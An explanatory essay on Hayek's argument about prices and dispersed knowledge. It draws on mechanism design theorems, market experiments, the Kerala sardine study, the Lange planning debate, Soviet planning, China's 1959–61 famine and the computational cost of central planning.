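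Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter proved in 1974 that no mechanism can use less information than the market if it always reaches an efficient result, one in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In 1982 James Jordan showed that only the market uses so little if, in addition, no trader may end up worse off than he started. Maskin (2015), in *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design*, restates both results for the individual. Each consumer must report at least k − 1 numbers and know at least k − 1 in any efficient mechanism, and under Jordan's extra condition any rival to the market requires him to report or know more. Maskin takes this to confirm Hayek's claim for economies without significant external effects, in which each person cares only about his own consumption. The proofs also assume that goods are finely divisible and that people generally prefer mixtures to extremes.

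Someone could try to get around a count of the numbers in a message by packing two numbers into one. Alternating the digits of 199 and 999 gives 199999, and anyone can recover both numbers from it. But if the receiver hears 200000, which is off by one, he recovers 200 and 0. Nisan and Segal (2006) note in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that such packing lets a small error in the message cause a huge error in its meaning. Mount and Reiter ruled it out by requiring messages to vary smoothly with people's circumstances. Whether their theorem holds depends on how this kind of rule is defined. Walker compared several definitions of informational efficiency in *On the informational size of message spaces* and found that the theorem holds under some, including the one he considered best, but not under others.

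Hayek was comparing prices with a system in which people tell the centre everything. Suppose there are 100 goods and each person could have any of ten amounts of each. That makes 10 to the power of 100 possible baskets, and a full report of someone's preferences would have to rank them all. With prices, the same person reads 99 prices and reports 99 quantities. Hurwicz and Marschak (2003), in *Finite allocation mechanisms*, showed that the price system keeps an advantage over full reporting when traders can choose only from a finite list of messages, as they must in practice.

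These counts measure only the message on which everyone finally agrees, as if someone who already knew the right prices announced them and each trader checked that they suited him. Real traders have to find those prices by bargaining, which may take many more messages, and Hayek had accused economists of ignoring that process. So the theorems support his claim that people need to know little once prices have settled, but they give much less support to the idea that markets settle quickly.

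The counts also assume that traders are honest. In a lecture published by the Nobel Prize (2018), Roger Myerson says that economic theory in Hayek's day could not answer questions about efficient institutions under incentive constraints. Reiter and Reichelstein (1988), in *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces*, calculated how much larger the message must be if no trader is to gain by changing his own part of it while the others keep to theirs. For n traders and k goods, the total is about n(k − 1) + k/(n − 1). With three traders and two goods, that raises the count from 3 to 4. With 1,000 traders and 100 goods, it adds about 0.1 to 99,000. Giving traders no reason to be dishonest therefore takes little extra communication in a large market, where a single trader can hardly move the price anyway.

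### When one price for each thing is not enough

Tonnes of tin are interchangeable, but many goods are worth more together than separately. Suppose a government sells two radio licences. One company needs both, values the pair at 10 and has no use for either alone. A second company would pay 6 for one licence and nothing extra for another. The best result is for the first company to get both. Separate prices can't achieve this, because each licence would have to cost at least 6 to deter the second company, and the first company won't pay 12 or more for the pair. With a special price of 8 for the pair and 7 for a single licence, the first company buys the pair and the second buys nothing.

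With L different items there are 2^L − 1 possible bundles, so thirty items make 1,073,741,823. Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure certain to find the most valuable allocation must reveal prices that support it, even if everybody reports truthfully, and that in general this requires a price for every bundle. With two bidders, it takes at least as much communication as describing one bidder's preferences in full. A government could instead auction everything as one lot, which for two bidders guarantees at least half the possible value. But guaranteeing any more than half in general still requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

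Some cases need less communication. If the items are substitutes in a strict sense, so that a rise in one price never makes a buyer want less of the others, a single price for each item is enough. It is not enough that each extra item adds less value than the last. For L identical items, such as tonnes of tin, an exact solution may still take L numbers, but a solution within any chosen margin of error takes communication that grows only with the logarithm of L, so going from a thousand units to a million roughly doubles it.

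The theorem strengthens Hayek's case in one respect, because it shows that even a procedure designed to avoid prices must produce them. But it applies to every procedure, so neither simple markets nor planning offices can guarantee the best use of goods whose values depend on each other in complicated ways. Real buyers often have simpler preferences than in the worst case, and an entrepreneur who sees that two goods are worth more together can buy both. Still, Hayek's example of a single raw material is close to the easiest case for a price system.

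### Markets in the laboratory

Vernon Smith, an American economist, tested how people find a market price. In an experiment he published in 1962, he gave each of eleven student buyers a card with the most he could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, from $0.75 to $3.25. Eleven sellers had cards with the least they could accept, over the same range. Nobody saw anyone else's card. In this double auction, buyers called out bids, sellers called out offers, and anyone could accept. Supply and demand theory predicted six sales at $2.00. In the first round the students made five sales at an average of $1.80. In the fifth round they made six, at an average of $2.03.

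Smith returned to these markets in a 1982 paper on what he called the "Hayek hypothesis", that trading rules are enough to produce efficient results even if every trader knows only his own values. The experiments he assembled supported it, as markets with only a handful of traders on each side captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) also cites theoretical work by Robert Wilson from 1985 as support for Hayek. In that work, double auctions combine private information more efficiently as the number of traders grows.

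In a 1993 paper, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder reported on double auctions in which computer programs made bids and offers at random and remembered nothing. Programs that could trade at a loss captured about 78 per cent of the possible gains on average. When a rule kept them from buying above their value or selling below their cost, the figure rose to nearly 99 per cent, about the same as business students achieved in the same markets. Much of the efficiency in Smith's results could therefore have come from the auction rules and budget limits, without any intelligence on the traders' part.

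This result fits Hayek's remark that people can benefit from rules they don't understand, and people sometimes cite it as further support for him. The random programs ignored prices, though, apart from the limit on losses. A market can therefore score 99 per cent for efficiency without anyone learning from a price, so efficiency alone is not evidence that knowledge has passed from one trader to another. The movement of Smith's prices from round to round is better evidence, since his students did adjust to the deals they had heard. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten later showed that random programs also fail to bring the average price to the predicted level when supply and demand have less convenient shapes.

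In all these experiments, each trader receives a card with a value printed on it. The experiments test whether a market can combine knowledge that people already have and can state exactly, so they leave Hayek's harder claims about skill and discovery untested.

### Mobile phones and sardines in Kerala

Robert Jensen studied a real market in the Indian state of Kerala, where fishermen sold sardines on the beach in the morning and unsold fish soon spoiled. At sea, they could not learn the prices at other beaches, and once they had landed at one, it was usually too late to try another. One morning in January 1997, the crews of 11 boats at Badagara beach found no buyers left and dumped their fish, while 27 buyers within 15 kilometres were about to go home without any.

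Phone companies then built towers along the coast, with signals that reached some 20 to 25 kilometres out to sea. One district got coverage in 1997, another in 1998 and a third in 2000. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing units and fifteen beach markets every week from 1996 to 2001, so he could compare each district with those that did not yet have phones. Before the towers, almost every boat sold at its home beach. Afterwards about a third sold elsewhere on a given day. The standard deviation of prices across beaches fell from 60–70 per cent of the average price to 15 per cent or less. Waste, previously 5 to 8 per cent of the catch, almost disappeared. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8 per cent, and consumers paid about 4 per cent less.

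The changes followed the towers from district to district, so a general improvement in fishing or transport is unlikely to explain them. The study illustrates Hayek's mechanism well, since a fisherman who phoned ashore needed to know the price at each beach but not why one was short of fish. It also shows that prices must reach people in time to be useful. Each beach had a price in 1996, but fishermen who heard it too late could not act on it. The overlapping fields of vision that Hayek described depended here on a telephone network.

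Sardines are an extreme case because they spoil within hours and the boats can change course. Jenny Aker found smaller effects for grain in Niger, where mobile phones reduced price differences between markets by 10 to 16 per cent. Jensen compared traders who had phone service with traders who didn't, so he did not test planning. A planning office with a radio might also have sent the Badagara boats to the waiting buyers, if it had known how much fish people at each beach still wanted to buy.

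### What prices leave out

A price reflects the costs and benefits to the people who trade, but sometimes others bear part of the cost. Suppose that producing a tonne of tin costs £20,000 and that the smelter's smoke also does £5,000 of damage to farmers downwind. The cannery values a tonne at £24,000, so it buys at £20,000, even though the full cost, including the damage, is £25,000. Only the solder maker values the tin at more than that. A tax of £5,000 a tonne would correct this while leaving each buyer to decide whether to buy. But the official who sets the tax has to find out how much harm the smoke does without a market price for it.

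Something similar happens with goods such as flood defences, which protect people whether or not they pay. Maskin quotes Hayek's admission that a market cannot provide goods that "cannot be confined to those who are willing to pay for them". In theory, prices can still work for such goods. In the scheme named after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl, each person has their own price for the same flood wall, and the prices add up to its cost. Tian (2001), in *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Lindahl Allocation Process*, proved that this scheme needs the smallest messages of any smooth, decentralised procedure that reaches an efficient result with public goods. But the scheme depends on honesty, and a householder can pay less for the same protection by understating what the wall is worth to him.

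Many private contracts have gaps too. Bowles points out that an employer cannot see how hard a worker works and that a bank cannot be sure how a borrower will use a loan. Neither can write a contract that covers everything they care about, so the wage or interest rate does not reflect part of what they exchange. Inside a company, owners and managers therefore face the same kind of information problem that Hayek attributed to a central planner. This weakens any simple contrast between uninformed planners and informed firms, although a badly informed firm can at least lose customers to a better-informed one.

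The price system also works less well as prices grow more rigid. Hayek conceded this, but he argued that other terms of a contract then do some of the adjusting. If tin stays at £15,000 after the flood, sellers may lengthen delivery times or demand larger orders. Buyers can infer from this that tin is scarce, but the tin may not go to the buyer who would produce the most value with it. A seller who favours his oldest customers might supply the pewter maker and turn away the cannery. The two tonnes would then produce £48,000 of value instead of £54,000.

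### Who pays for finding things out

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz raised a different difficulty in 1980. Prices that fully reveal costly information would destroy the incentive to collect it. If share prices reflected everything researchers learned, anyone could look up the price for free and do as well as those who paid for research, so nobody would pay for it. But if nobody did research, prices would reflect none of it, and anyone who did some could make a profit, so that situation couldn't last either.

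In their model, people also buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. An outsider who sees a price rise can't be sure whether it reflects good news or chance. Researchers profit from this uncertainty, and more people take up research until the advantage just covers its cost. With a the traders' aversion to risk and c the cost of research, the balance comes where

(variance of the return for someone who knows only the price) ÷ (variance for a researcher) = e to the power of 2ac

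If a times c is 0.1, the ratio is about 1.22, so someone who relies on the price must face 22 per cent more variance than a researcher for research to be worth its cost. As research becomes cheaper, the ratio approaches 1 and prices become almost fully informative.

Grossman and Stiglitz's argument refutes the idea that market prices contain everything anyone knows, but Hayek claimed less than that. He wrote that adjustments are probably never perfect and that it is enough of a marvel if people "move in the right direction". He also thought that dealers who profit from price differences do useful work, which is close to what Grossman and Stiglitz require. And people gain much local knowledge at no extra cost through their work, as a pewter maker learns what tin is worth to him by making pewter. The problem is most serious where knowledge is expensive to produce and easy to read from a price,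 as with research into a company's prospects. Markets may support too little of this research, and the model doesn't show that researchers' profits match the benefit to everyone else.

### Accepting the mechanism without laissez-faire

In their 2017 article on Hayek and what they called the "market algorithm", Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi admired his account of the economy as a system that processes scattered information and shared his dissatisfaction with theories that start from equilibrium. But they denied that his preference for largely unregulated markets follows from that account. A market can use dispersed knowledge better than a planner and still produce pollution or a financial crash.

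Their argument is especially strong for assets that people buy in order to resell. The pewter maker compares the price of tin with what he can earn from it, so a rise makes him buy less. But someone who buys shares may take a rise as a sign that others know something, and buy more. That buying pushes the price up further, even if nobody had any news to begin with. Vernon Smith saw this in a later experiment with Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams, published in 1988. The traders dealt in an asset that paid an average of 24 cents in each of fifteen periods, so at the start it was worth an average of $3.60 to someone who held it to the end. Although the traders knew the odds of each payment, in most of the markets the price climbed well above the value of the remaining payments and then crashed.

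Hayek could answer that officials also get carried away, and have less of their own money at stake. In his 1945 essay, he denied that markets must be the best possible system just because they developed without design. He claimed only that nobody had yet designed an alternative that kept certain features of the existing system, particularly people's freedom to choose their pursuits and so use their own knowledge and skill. A tax on smelter smoke or a limit on borrowing to buy shares leaves people most of that freedom, so the tin example is no reason to reject either policy, as long as officials can learn enough to set it sensibly.

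## Planning boards and the record of planned economies

The Polish socialist economist Oskar Lange (1904–1965) thought he had designed such an alternative nine years before Hayek's 1945 essay. In 1934, he and Marek Breit had outlined a version of socialism in which the government owned every plant and each industry formed a monopoly, according to Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange*. Lange's *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) answered Mises and Hayek. He agreed with Mises that planners need prices that reflect scarcity, but denied that these had to come from a market in machines and materials. He argued that a planning board could set them and correct its own mistakes.

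### Lange's procedure

Hayek described the scheme before attacking it. Under it, people choose their own jobs and spend their wages as they like, and ordinary markets set wages and the prices of consumer goods. The state owns most of industry, though some small private firms remain. The board publishes a list of prices for everything else, such as coal, steel and machines, and managers must treat these prices as fixed.

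Managers also follow two rules. The first is to produce at the lowest average cost by choosing the cheapest mix of materials, machines and labour at the listed prices. The second is to expand output until marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, equals the price. Friedman, in *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy*, points out that a profit-seeking firm would do the same under perfect competition. If another tonne of coal costs £18 to mine and the price is £20, some buyer values it at more than the resources needed to mine it, so the mine should produce it.

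The board then looks for shortages and surpluses. It raises the price of anything in shortage and lowers the price of anything in surplus. In symbols:

p(t+1) = p(t) + a·z(p(t))

Here p(t) is the list of prices in round t, and z is excess demand, the amount buyers want at those prices minus the amount managers supply. The positive number a sets how strongly the board reacts.

Suppose the state owns ten coal mines (all figures are invented). In each mine, marginal cost starts at £10 a tonne and rises by £2 for every thousand tonnes produced, so at a price of £20 each manager produces 5,000 tonnes. Buyers want 150,000 tonnes at £20, and 5,000 tonnes fewer for every £1 the price rises. The board raises the price by £5 for every 100,000 tonnes of shortage.

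| Round | Price per tonne | Mines supply (tonnes) | Buyers want (tonnes) | Shortage (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20.00 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | £25.00 | 75,000 | 125,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | £27.50 | 87,500 | 112,500 | 25,000 |

The shortage halves each time, and the price approaches £30, where buyers want the 100,000 tonnes that the mines produce. The board never learns any mine's costs or what coal is worth to any customer. This method is a good answer to Hayek's 1935 argument that planners would need to inventory every machine and solve hundreds of thousands of equations. It also doesn't require managers to pass their skill on to the board, since the manager who knows the coal seam decides how to work it.

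The board does have to choose *a*, the amount it changes the price for a given shortage, without knowing how strongly buyers and mines will respond. If it added £20 for every 100,000 tonnes of shortage, the price would jump from £20 to £40. The mines would then produce 100,000 tonnes too many, the board would cut the price back to £20, and the cycle would repeat for ever.

With several goods, even small steps may fail. In 1960 the American economist Herbert Scarf published an example with three goods and three people, here called Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, because neither is useful to her without the other. Likewise, Bob owns one unit of good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3, and Carol owns one unit of good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1. If all three prices are equal, supply equals demand for every good.

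Now suppose good 1 costs £2 and the others cost £1 each. Ann can afford two-thirds of a unit of each good she wants, Bob half a unit and Carol a third. Total demand is exactly 1 for good 1, 7/6 for good 2 and 5/6 for good 3. Good 1 is overpriced but has neither a shortage nor a surplus, so the board leaves its price alone, raises the price of good 2 and lowers that of good 3. Good 1 gets cheaper later, but by then good 2 has become too expensive, and good 3 follows, so the prices keep cycling and never reach the level at which supply equals demand for all three goods.

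Theorists had used the same rule to describe how competitive markets find their prices, so Scarf's example is as much a problem for them as for Lange. Kenneth Arrow, Henry Block and Leonid Hurwicz had shown in 1959 that prices settle under this rule if all goods are substitutes, so that a rise in one price increases demand for the others. But a rise in the price of coal reduces demand for furnaces, and the same is true of wagons and rails.

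### Hayek's reply of 1940

Hayek reviewed Lange's essay together with a longer book in which H. D. Dickinson made much the same proposal. He accepted that trial and error could find the right prices if conditions stayed the same for long periods. Because conditions change, he thought the question was which method adjusts faster and more completely. He compared the board's economy to an army in which every man moves only on special command, and by the exact distance headquarters has ordered. The comparison was unfair to Lange, whose board sets only the prices and leaves managers to decide how much to produce and how.

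But a planning board would change prices more slowly than a market does. Market prices change as soon as the people directly concerned know that something has happened, while the board would have to wait for reports, check them, resolve contradictions and then notify everyone. A manager also needs the prices of possible substitutes for his materials, so the board would have to publish complete price lists, which it could do only at intervals. Hayek complained that Lange never settled how long a list would stay in force. Lange wrote in one place of surpluses and shortages showing up at the end of an accounting period, and in another of constant adjustment.

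In the coal example, the interval matters a great deal, because during the first round buyers want 150,000 tonnes and get 50,000. Lange ruled out rationing, because a price is a reliable guide only if people can buy as much as they want at that price, but with this shortage some buyers have to go without. A steelworks that cannot get coal at £20 is not allowed to offer £22, so it burns something worse, and its costs no longer reflect the best way of making steel. A manager who cannot sell at the listed price has to stop production, whereas a private firm would lower its price. When coal is short, managers also know that the board will raise the price, but Lange wanted them to treat prices as constant. Hayek asked whether they had to act as if they didn't know, and who would be responsible for losses when the board changed a price at the wrong time.

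Lange's defenders could answer much of this criticism. The board could revise its list more often and keep stocks of coal to cover temporary shortages. Private firms also print catalogues and hold their prices for months. Hayek himself called the difference in speed a matter of practical judgement and offered no measurements.

Planning boards would have more trouble with goods that are not standard. Much of heavy industry, which socialists wanted to take over first, makes ships, buildings and machines to order. Nobody produces the same ship twice in a short time, and different yards compete for each contract. A board cannot observe a surplus of a ship that has not been built. Hayek argued that the board would have to examine the estimates of every possible supplier and buyer, which would take far too long, or simply approve whatever price they agreed on, which would make its role a formality.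 Even for standard goods, one price would have to cover a whole class, so a manager could gain nothing from a bargain that depended on quality, place or timing.

A defender of the planning board could propose letting shipyards and their customers negotiate freely. That would work, but it would replace the board with a market in the kind of goods that Mises had said socialism could not price.

The two rules also assume that managers already know the lowest cost, which Hayek thought had to be discovered through competition. Under Lange's scheme, an outsider with a cheaper method may not undercut the listed price. He first has to convince the board that his method is cheaper, without being able to prove it by experiment. Lange did allow small private firms, which Hayek had set aside. According to *Oskar Lange's Market Socialism*, Lange credited the private sector with "a pliability and flexibility"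 that only private initiative can provide. But small firms do not fully answer the objection, because an entrant with a better way of making steel would not stay small for long, and the scheme has no place for a large private steelmaker.

Hayek's last difficulty was how to judge managers. An auditor can find out what a manager spent, but to enforce the first rule he would also have to find out what the manager could have spent by doing things differently, which means repeating all his calculations. A manager would then care less about being right than about proving he had acted reasonably. Dickinson proposed paying bonuses and treating losses as a sign of failure, but Hayek thought this would make managers afraid of any risk. The second rule, that price should equal marginal cost, makes the accounts even harder to interpret. Where each extra unit costs less to supply than the average, as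 on a half-empty railway, that price does not cover total cost, so a manager who obeys the rule perfectly makes a loss.

The problem becomes acute with new investment. The board would bear all the risk of its loans because the managers it lent to, unlike a bank's borrowers, would have no property to lose. Hayek concluded that the board would have to decide for itself which plants should grow, and that nobody could then say whether the manager or the official was responsible for a mistake.

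Defenders of Lange can reply that the managers of a large private company also spend other people's money and write reports to justify themselves. This is a fair answer to the idea that only owners can manage well, but it is less convincing about investment. A private company that has backed the wrong plant can run out of money while its rivals carry on with different plans, whereas under Lange's scheme one board finances all the firms.

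Lange received Hayek's article in the summer of 1940 and promised to write a reply that autumn. Kowalik (1987), in *Oskar Lange's Lectures on the Economic Operation of a Socialist Society*, reports that Lange did not take up the argument until 25 years later. When his publisher wanted a second edition in 1945, Lange eventually answered that his views had moved too far from the original for a revision to work. Kowalik thinks the most obvious explanation is that Lange had come to favour a mixed economy with a full market mechanism. Hayek may have influenced that change, but Kowalik does not say so.

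### Soviet planning

The Soviet Union did not use Lange's procedure. In *Soviet Pricing, Profits and Technological Choice* (1976), Manove contrasts Lange's prices, which were meant to reflect scarcity, with an official Soviet policy of setting producers' prices so that normally run enterprises made a profit. Such prices follow costs and need not rise when a material runs short, so the Soviet record cannot show whether Lange's scheme would have worked. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), Fernández Salguero warns that people in this debate often judge one institution by a theorem about its ideal form and the other by a historical failure.

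Gosplan, the state planning committee in Moscow, worked mainly with material balances, which were tables like Neurath's that compared the expected supply of each important material with the amount users requested. If users request 110 million tonnes of steel and only 100 million are available (the figures are invented), the planners can order the mills to make 10 million more. If a tonne of steel takes a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal uses a tenth of a tonne of steel, the mills need 10 million more tonnes of coal, and the mines need another million tonnes of steel to produce it. Making that steel takes another million tonnes of coal, and so on, so the mills must produce about 11.1 million extra tonnes of steel in total.

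Planners working by hand could not follow each change through the balances for hundreds of other materials. They often stopped early and cut deliveries to low-priority users, or raised a target without supplying the materials to meet it. Albert and Hahnel, who also criticize markets, call the method "demonstrably inefficient" in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*.

After the Soviet archives opened in the 1990s, historians could read what planners had written to one another. Paul Gregory, in *The Political Economy of Stalinism* (2004), found that Gosplan planned only broad categories of goods, left the details to the ministries and kept revising the figures during the year, so that a final plan hardly existed. The "single plan" of Hayek's definition was therefore looser in practice than its supporters or critics supposed. Officials spent much of their working day bargaining over supplies.

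Each factory received an output target, and its managers earned bonuses for meeting it. Suppose a plant can make 120 tractors a year, and its director tells the ministry it can make 100. If he gets a target of 100, he can meet it even when a machine breaks down or a delivery fails. If he makes all 120, next year's target is likely to be 120, because planners started from the previous year's result. So he makes perhaps 102 and hides the rest of his capacity. The planners know directors do this, so they add 10 per cent to whatever a director reports. An honest director who reports 120 then gets a target of 132, which he cannot meet. Joseph Berliner described this behaviour in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), drawing on interviews with former Soviet managers, who also hoarded materials as insurance. Mark Harrison later studied party investigators' files from 1943 to 1962 and found managers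 who falsified their output figures, often with the help of others.

Planners also have to set targets in something they can measure. Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that a factory made its chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners measured its output in tonnes. The workers no doubt knew what a good chandelier looked like, but they earned no extra money for making one.

These faults did not prevent the Soviet Union from building a large steel and arms industry quickly. Kowalik notes that in 1943 Lange described the Soviet economy as a war economy that subordinated everything to industrialisation and preparation for war. A government with a few overriding aims can supply those industries with materials first and leave the shortages to everyone else. It needs to know much less than a government trying to supply what millions of households want.

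### The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961

Knowing too little did far more harm in China, where between 16.5 and 45 million people died of hunger in about three years during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign for rapid industrialisation. The government had taken over the production and distribution of food, banned private trade in grain and stopped peasants from moving elsewhere. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) asked why so many people died when there was, on average, enough food. A Marginal Revolution blog post, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* (2010), praised an earlier version of the paper as an applied study of Mises and Hayek. The paper is much closer to Hayek, since the government's trouble was getting facts about harvests in time.

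Output per person fell by about 15 per cent in 1959. Even so, after the state took its share, the countryside in the 19 provinces that Meng and colleagues studied kept enough grain for 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed an average of about 804 calories a day to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth. The grain must therefore have been very unevenly distributed. They also found that during the famine, but not in other years, provinces that produced more food per person had higher death rates.

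Their explanation is the way the state collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests. Officials often needed more than a year to establish how much a region had produced, so quotas were based on harvests from two or more years before. The state also took a larger share from productive regions. Meng and colleagues illustrate the result with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of grain to survive. Region A harvests 250 tons in a normal year and region B 170. One year in five, both harvests fall by a fifth, to 200 and 136 tons. The government sets its quotas to give everyone the same amount on average.

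| | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harvest (tons) | 240 | 163 | 0 |
| Fixed quota (tons) | gives up 106 | gives up 29 | receives 134 |
| Left in a normal year (tons) | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Left in a bad year (tons) | 94 | 107 | 134 |

In the bad year, the richer farming region starves. The country still has 336 tons, enough to give everyone 112, but the quota doesn't depend on the harvest.

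Local leaders had inflated the official figures, so to test this, Meng and colleagues estimated harvests from weather, soil, land area and rural population, based on how these related to output in years outside the Great Leap. They also checked the pattern in 511 counties, using the number of survivors of each birth year in the 1990 census as a sign of the famine's severity. They then calculated how far each province's harvest fell short of what the government would have expected from earlier years. Deaths rose with this shortfall, and their model implies that 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths would not have occurred if every province had met expectations.

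The range comes from different versions of the model, and the paper describes the calculation as crude. It uses a reconstruction of the government's expectations because the actual forecast for each province was unavailable. It also cannot separate deaths caused by taking too much grain from deaths caused by sending relief too late. The government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, after many of the victims had died. Still, political zeal alone can't easily explain the pattern. Productive provinces had, if anything, pursued the Great Leap less zealously than others, and the link between productivity and deaths remained after controlling for several measures of zeal.

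### Knowledge, incentives and political power

These histories involve ignorance, dishonesty and coercion, and Hayek's argument about knowledge explains only some of what went wrong. The problems it explains would have remained even if every official and manager had been honest and hard-working. Gosplan would still have had to follow each change through hundreds of balances, and Chinese officials would still have needed months to measure a harvest. But the tractor factory would have reported its true capacity. Its director knew the figure and could easily have put it in a letter, so he withheld it because of his incentives.

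In principle, planners can fix that problem without knowing any more than they do now. In 1976 the American economist Martin Weitzman analysed a bonus scheme from a recent Soviet reform. For example, if the ministry proposes a target of 100 tractors, the director can choose a different one. He earns 2 roubles for each tractor he adds to the target and 1 rouble for each tractor he makes beyond it, and he loses 3 for each one he falls short. If he can make 120, he earns the most by setting the target at 120, which brings him 40 roubles. Keeping it at 100 would earn him 20, and promising 130 would earn him 60 but lose him 30. The scheme breaks down, however, if the ministry uses this year's target to set next year's starting point, because the director then has a reason to hide his capacity again. It also reveals only what the director already knows, and would not help him find a cheaper way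 to make tractors.

In China the two problems made each other worse. Local leaders under-reported harvests to keep grain for their villages, and over-reported them to please their superiors. Meng and colleagues suggest that a fixed quota had one advantage for the government, since nobody has a reason to falsify this year's report if the quota does not depend on it. But a fixed quota also does not change when local leaders truthfully report a bad harvest.

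Some of those reports did reach the top leaders. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned other leaders of the danger of famine, but they collected the autumn quotas regardless. A purge in 1957 had removed many of the statisticians who might have backed him. Mao also cut the meetings of the small committee that set quotas from twice a week to six a year. Better reporting from the villages would have done little good while the leaders were unwilling to believe it. The peasants knew they were starving, but they had no right to keep the grain, buy more or leave.

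People with power also decide what a plan is for. In a 2003 article, Valery Lazarev and Paul Gregory studied who received cars and trucks from Stalin's government and found that political favour explained the allocation better than the needs of production did. Hayek had argued more generally in 1940 that a plan for a whole economy requires more agreement about which needs matter most than people have, so he expected planners to produce agreement by force and propaganda. He could quote Dickinson, who wanted public advertising to steer demand while people kept "the subjective impression of free choice". *Knowledge and Power* connects this with the argument about knowledge. Without a market to determine who gets what, somebody needs the discretion to decide, and that person can use it for other purposes.

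The connection is plausible, but the harm depends on how much the government takes and on whether anyone can refuse. Markets can also fail to prevent famine. In Bengal in 1943, as the economist Amartya Sen showed, many rural labourers starved partly because they could not afford food that others had to sell. Meng and colleagues point out that China largely kept its quota system after 1961. The state cut its share of the harvest from almost 30 per cent at the peak to about 10 per cent by 1965, and again let families store their own grain. Officials could still misjudge a harvest, but most villages now had enough to eat even when they did.

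## Whether computers and AI could do the planner's work

Lange finally answered Hayek in "The Computer and the Market", an essay published in 1967, two years after Lange's death. He wrote that if he were starting again, he would put the equations of supply and demand into an electronic computer and have the solution "in less than a second". He now thought of the market as a pre-electronic computing device that solves the same equations by trial and error. It is slow, it overshoots, and it may never reach the solution. Each wrong price along the way also makes some people richer and others poorer.

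Lange did not propose to abolish the market, and he conceded that some problems might involve too many goods for any computer. Socialist countries already sold consumer goods through shops, and he thought a computer's forecasts would still have to be tested there. He trusted computers more for long-term investment, because today's prices reflect conditions that a large investment will change.

In a 1982 article, Hayek attacked the widespread belief that Lange had refuted Mises in the 1930s. He objected that Lange had assumed the planners already had the data. The economist Peter Boettke recounts the article in his chapter of Niemietz's *Hayek's Nobel 50 Years On* (2024), a collection from a free-market think tank in London. Boettke faults Lange's 1967 essay for treating the planners' problem as one of computation. He adds that the Italian economist Enrico Barone, whose 1908 equations gave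 socialists this idea, never claimed that a ministry could solve them on paper alone. Barone thought it would have to find the cheapest methods of production by experiment.

### Balancing a plan by computer

In the early 1990s, the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell worked out how long a planner's calculation would take, using an estimate that the Soviet economy had about 10 million distinct products. Once planners have decided what should reach consumers, they must solve equations for the total output of every product, including the coal used to make steel and the steel used in coal mines. The standard textbook method would have taken a mid-1980s supercomputer about 1.5 million years.

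But planners can start from a guess and correct it in rounds, and each product uses only a small fraction of the others directly. If each has 100 direct inputs and 20 rounds are enough, the number of steps is

10,000,000 × 100 × 20 = 20 billion

At ten machine instructions per step, the same supercomputer would finish in about 17 minutes. Gosplan's planners worked by hand and often stopped after a few rounds, so computers could have solved that part of their problem.

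However, balancing a plan only ensures that it is consistent. The calculation assumes one known recipe for each product, so Mises's engineers could not use it to choose between the tunnel and the valley route. Cockshott and Cottrell wanted to choose the methods that took the least labour in total. Workers would receive certificates for their hours and spend them in shops, where prices would move with demand. If people paid 12 hours' worth of certificates for a lamp that took 10 hours to make, the planners would order more lamps.

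To collect the data, Cockshott and Cottrell proposed a national network of cheap personal computers, with spreadsheets describing how each enterprise produced its goods. A spreadsheet contains only what a manager knows and chooses to type, so the director who told his ministry he could make 100 tractors could have typed 100 into a spreadsheet too. Cockshott and Cottrell had a better answer on new methods. Society would set aside part of its labour for experiments, and two or more agencies would allocate it, so that an inventor refused by one agency could try another. This would partly help Hayek's outsider with a cheaper method, though officials would still choose whom to fund.

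### The cost of finding the best plan

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had developed a way to choose among methods, which economists now call linear programming. It finds the largest total that a set of limits allows. Suppose a ministry has 130,000 tons of steel and 17 million hours of labour, and wants as many of Mises's railways as possible. If it builds x by the tunnel route and y by the valley route, the limits are

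5,000x + 8,000y ≤ 130,000 (tons of steel)

1,000,000x + 700,000y ≤ 17,000,000 (hours of labour)

The best plan is ten railways of each kind. Another 1,000 tons of steel or another 100,000 hours of labour would each add a fifteenth of a railway to the total, so in this plan a ton of steel is worth 100 hours of labour. Economists call such values shadow prices. They give the ministry a rate for exchanging steel for labour, although nobody has bought or sold either. If Mises meant that only a market could produce such a rate, he was wrong. But this does not answer Hayek's question of how the ministry learned the tons and hours in the first place.

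The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated what this calculation would cost for the whole Soviet economy. He used the best guarantee he knew for "interior-point" methods, the fastest then available. The number of arithmetic operations they need is proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities to decide, m is the number of limits and ε is the error the planners will tolerate. If m grows no faster than n, the work grows like n to the power of 3.5, so a problem a thousand times as large takes about 30 billion times as long.

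In 2012 commercial software could solve a problem with 12 million quantities in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and Shalizi generously assumes one second. One estimate put the number of Soviet products at 12 million, but a plan must also include each product's location, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow and a plan that ignores location cannot arrange transport. With a thousand locations there are 12 billion quantities to decide. Computing time grows much faster than the number of quantities, so the calculation takes 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

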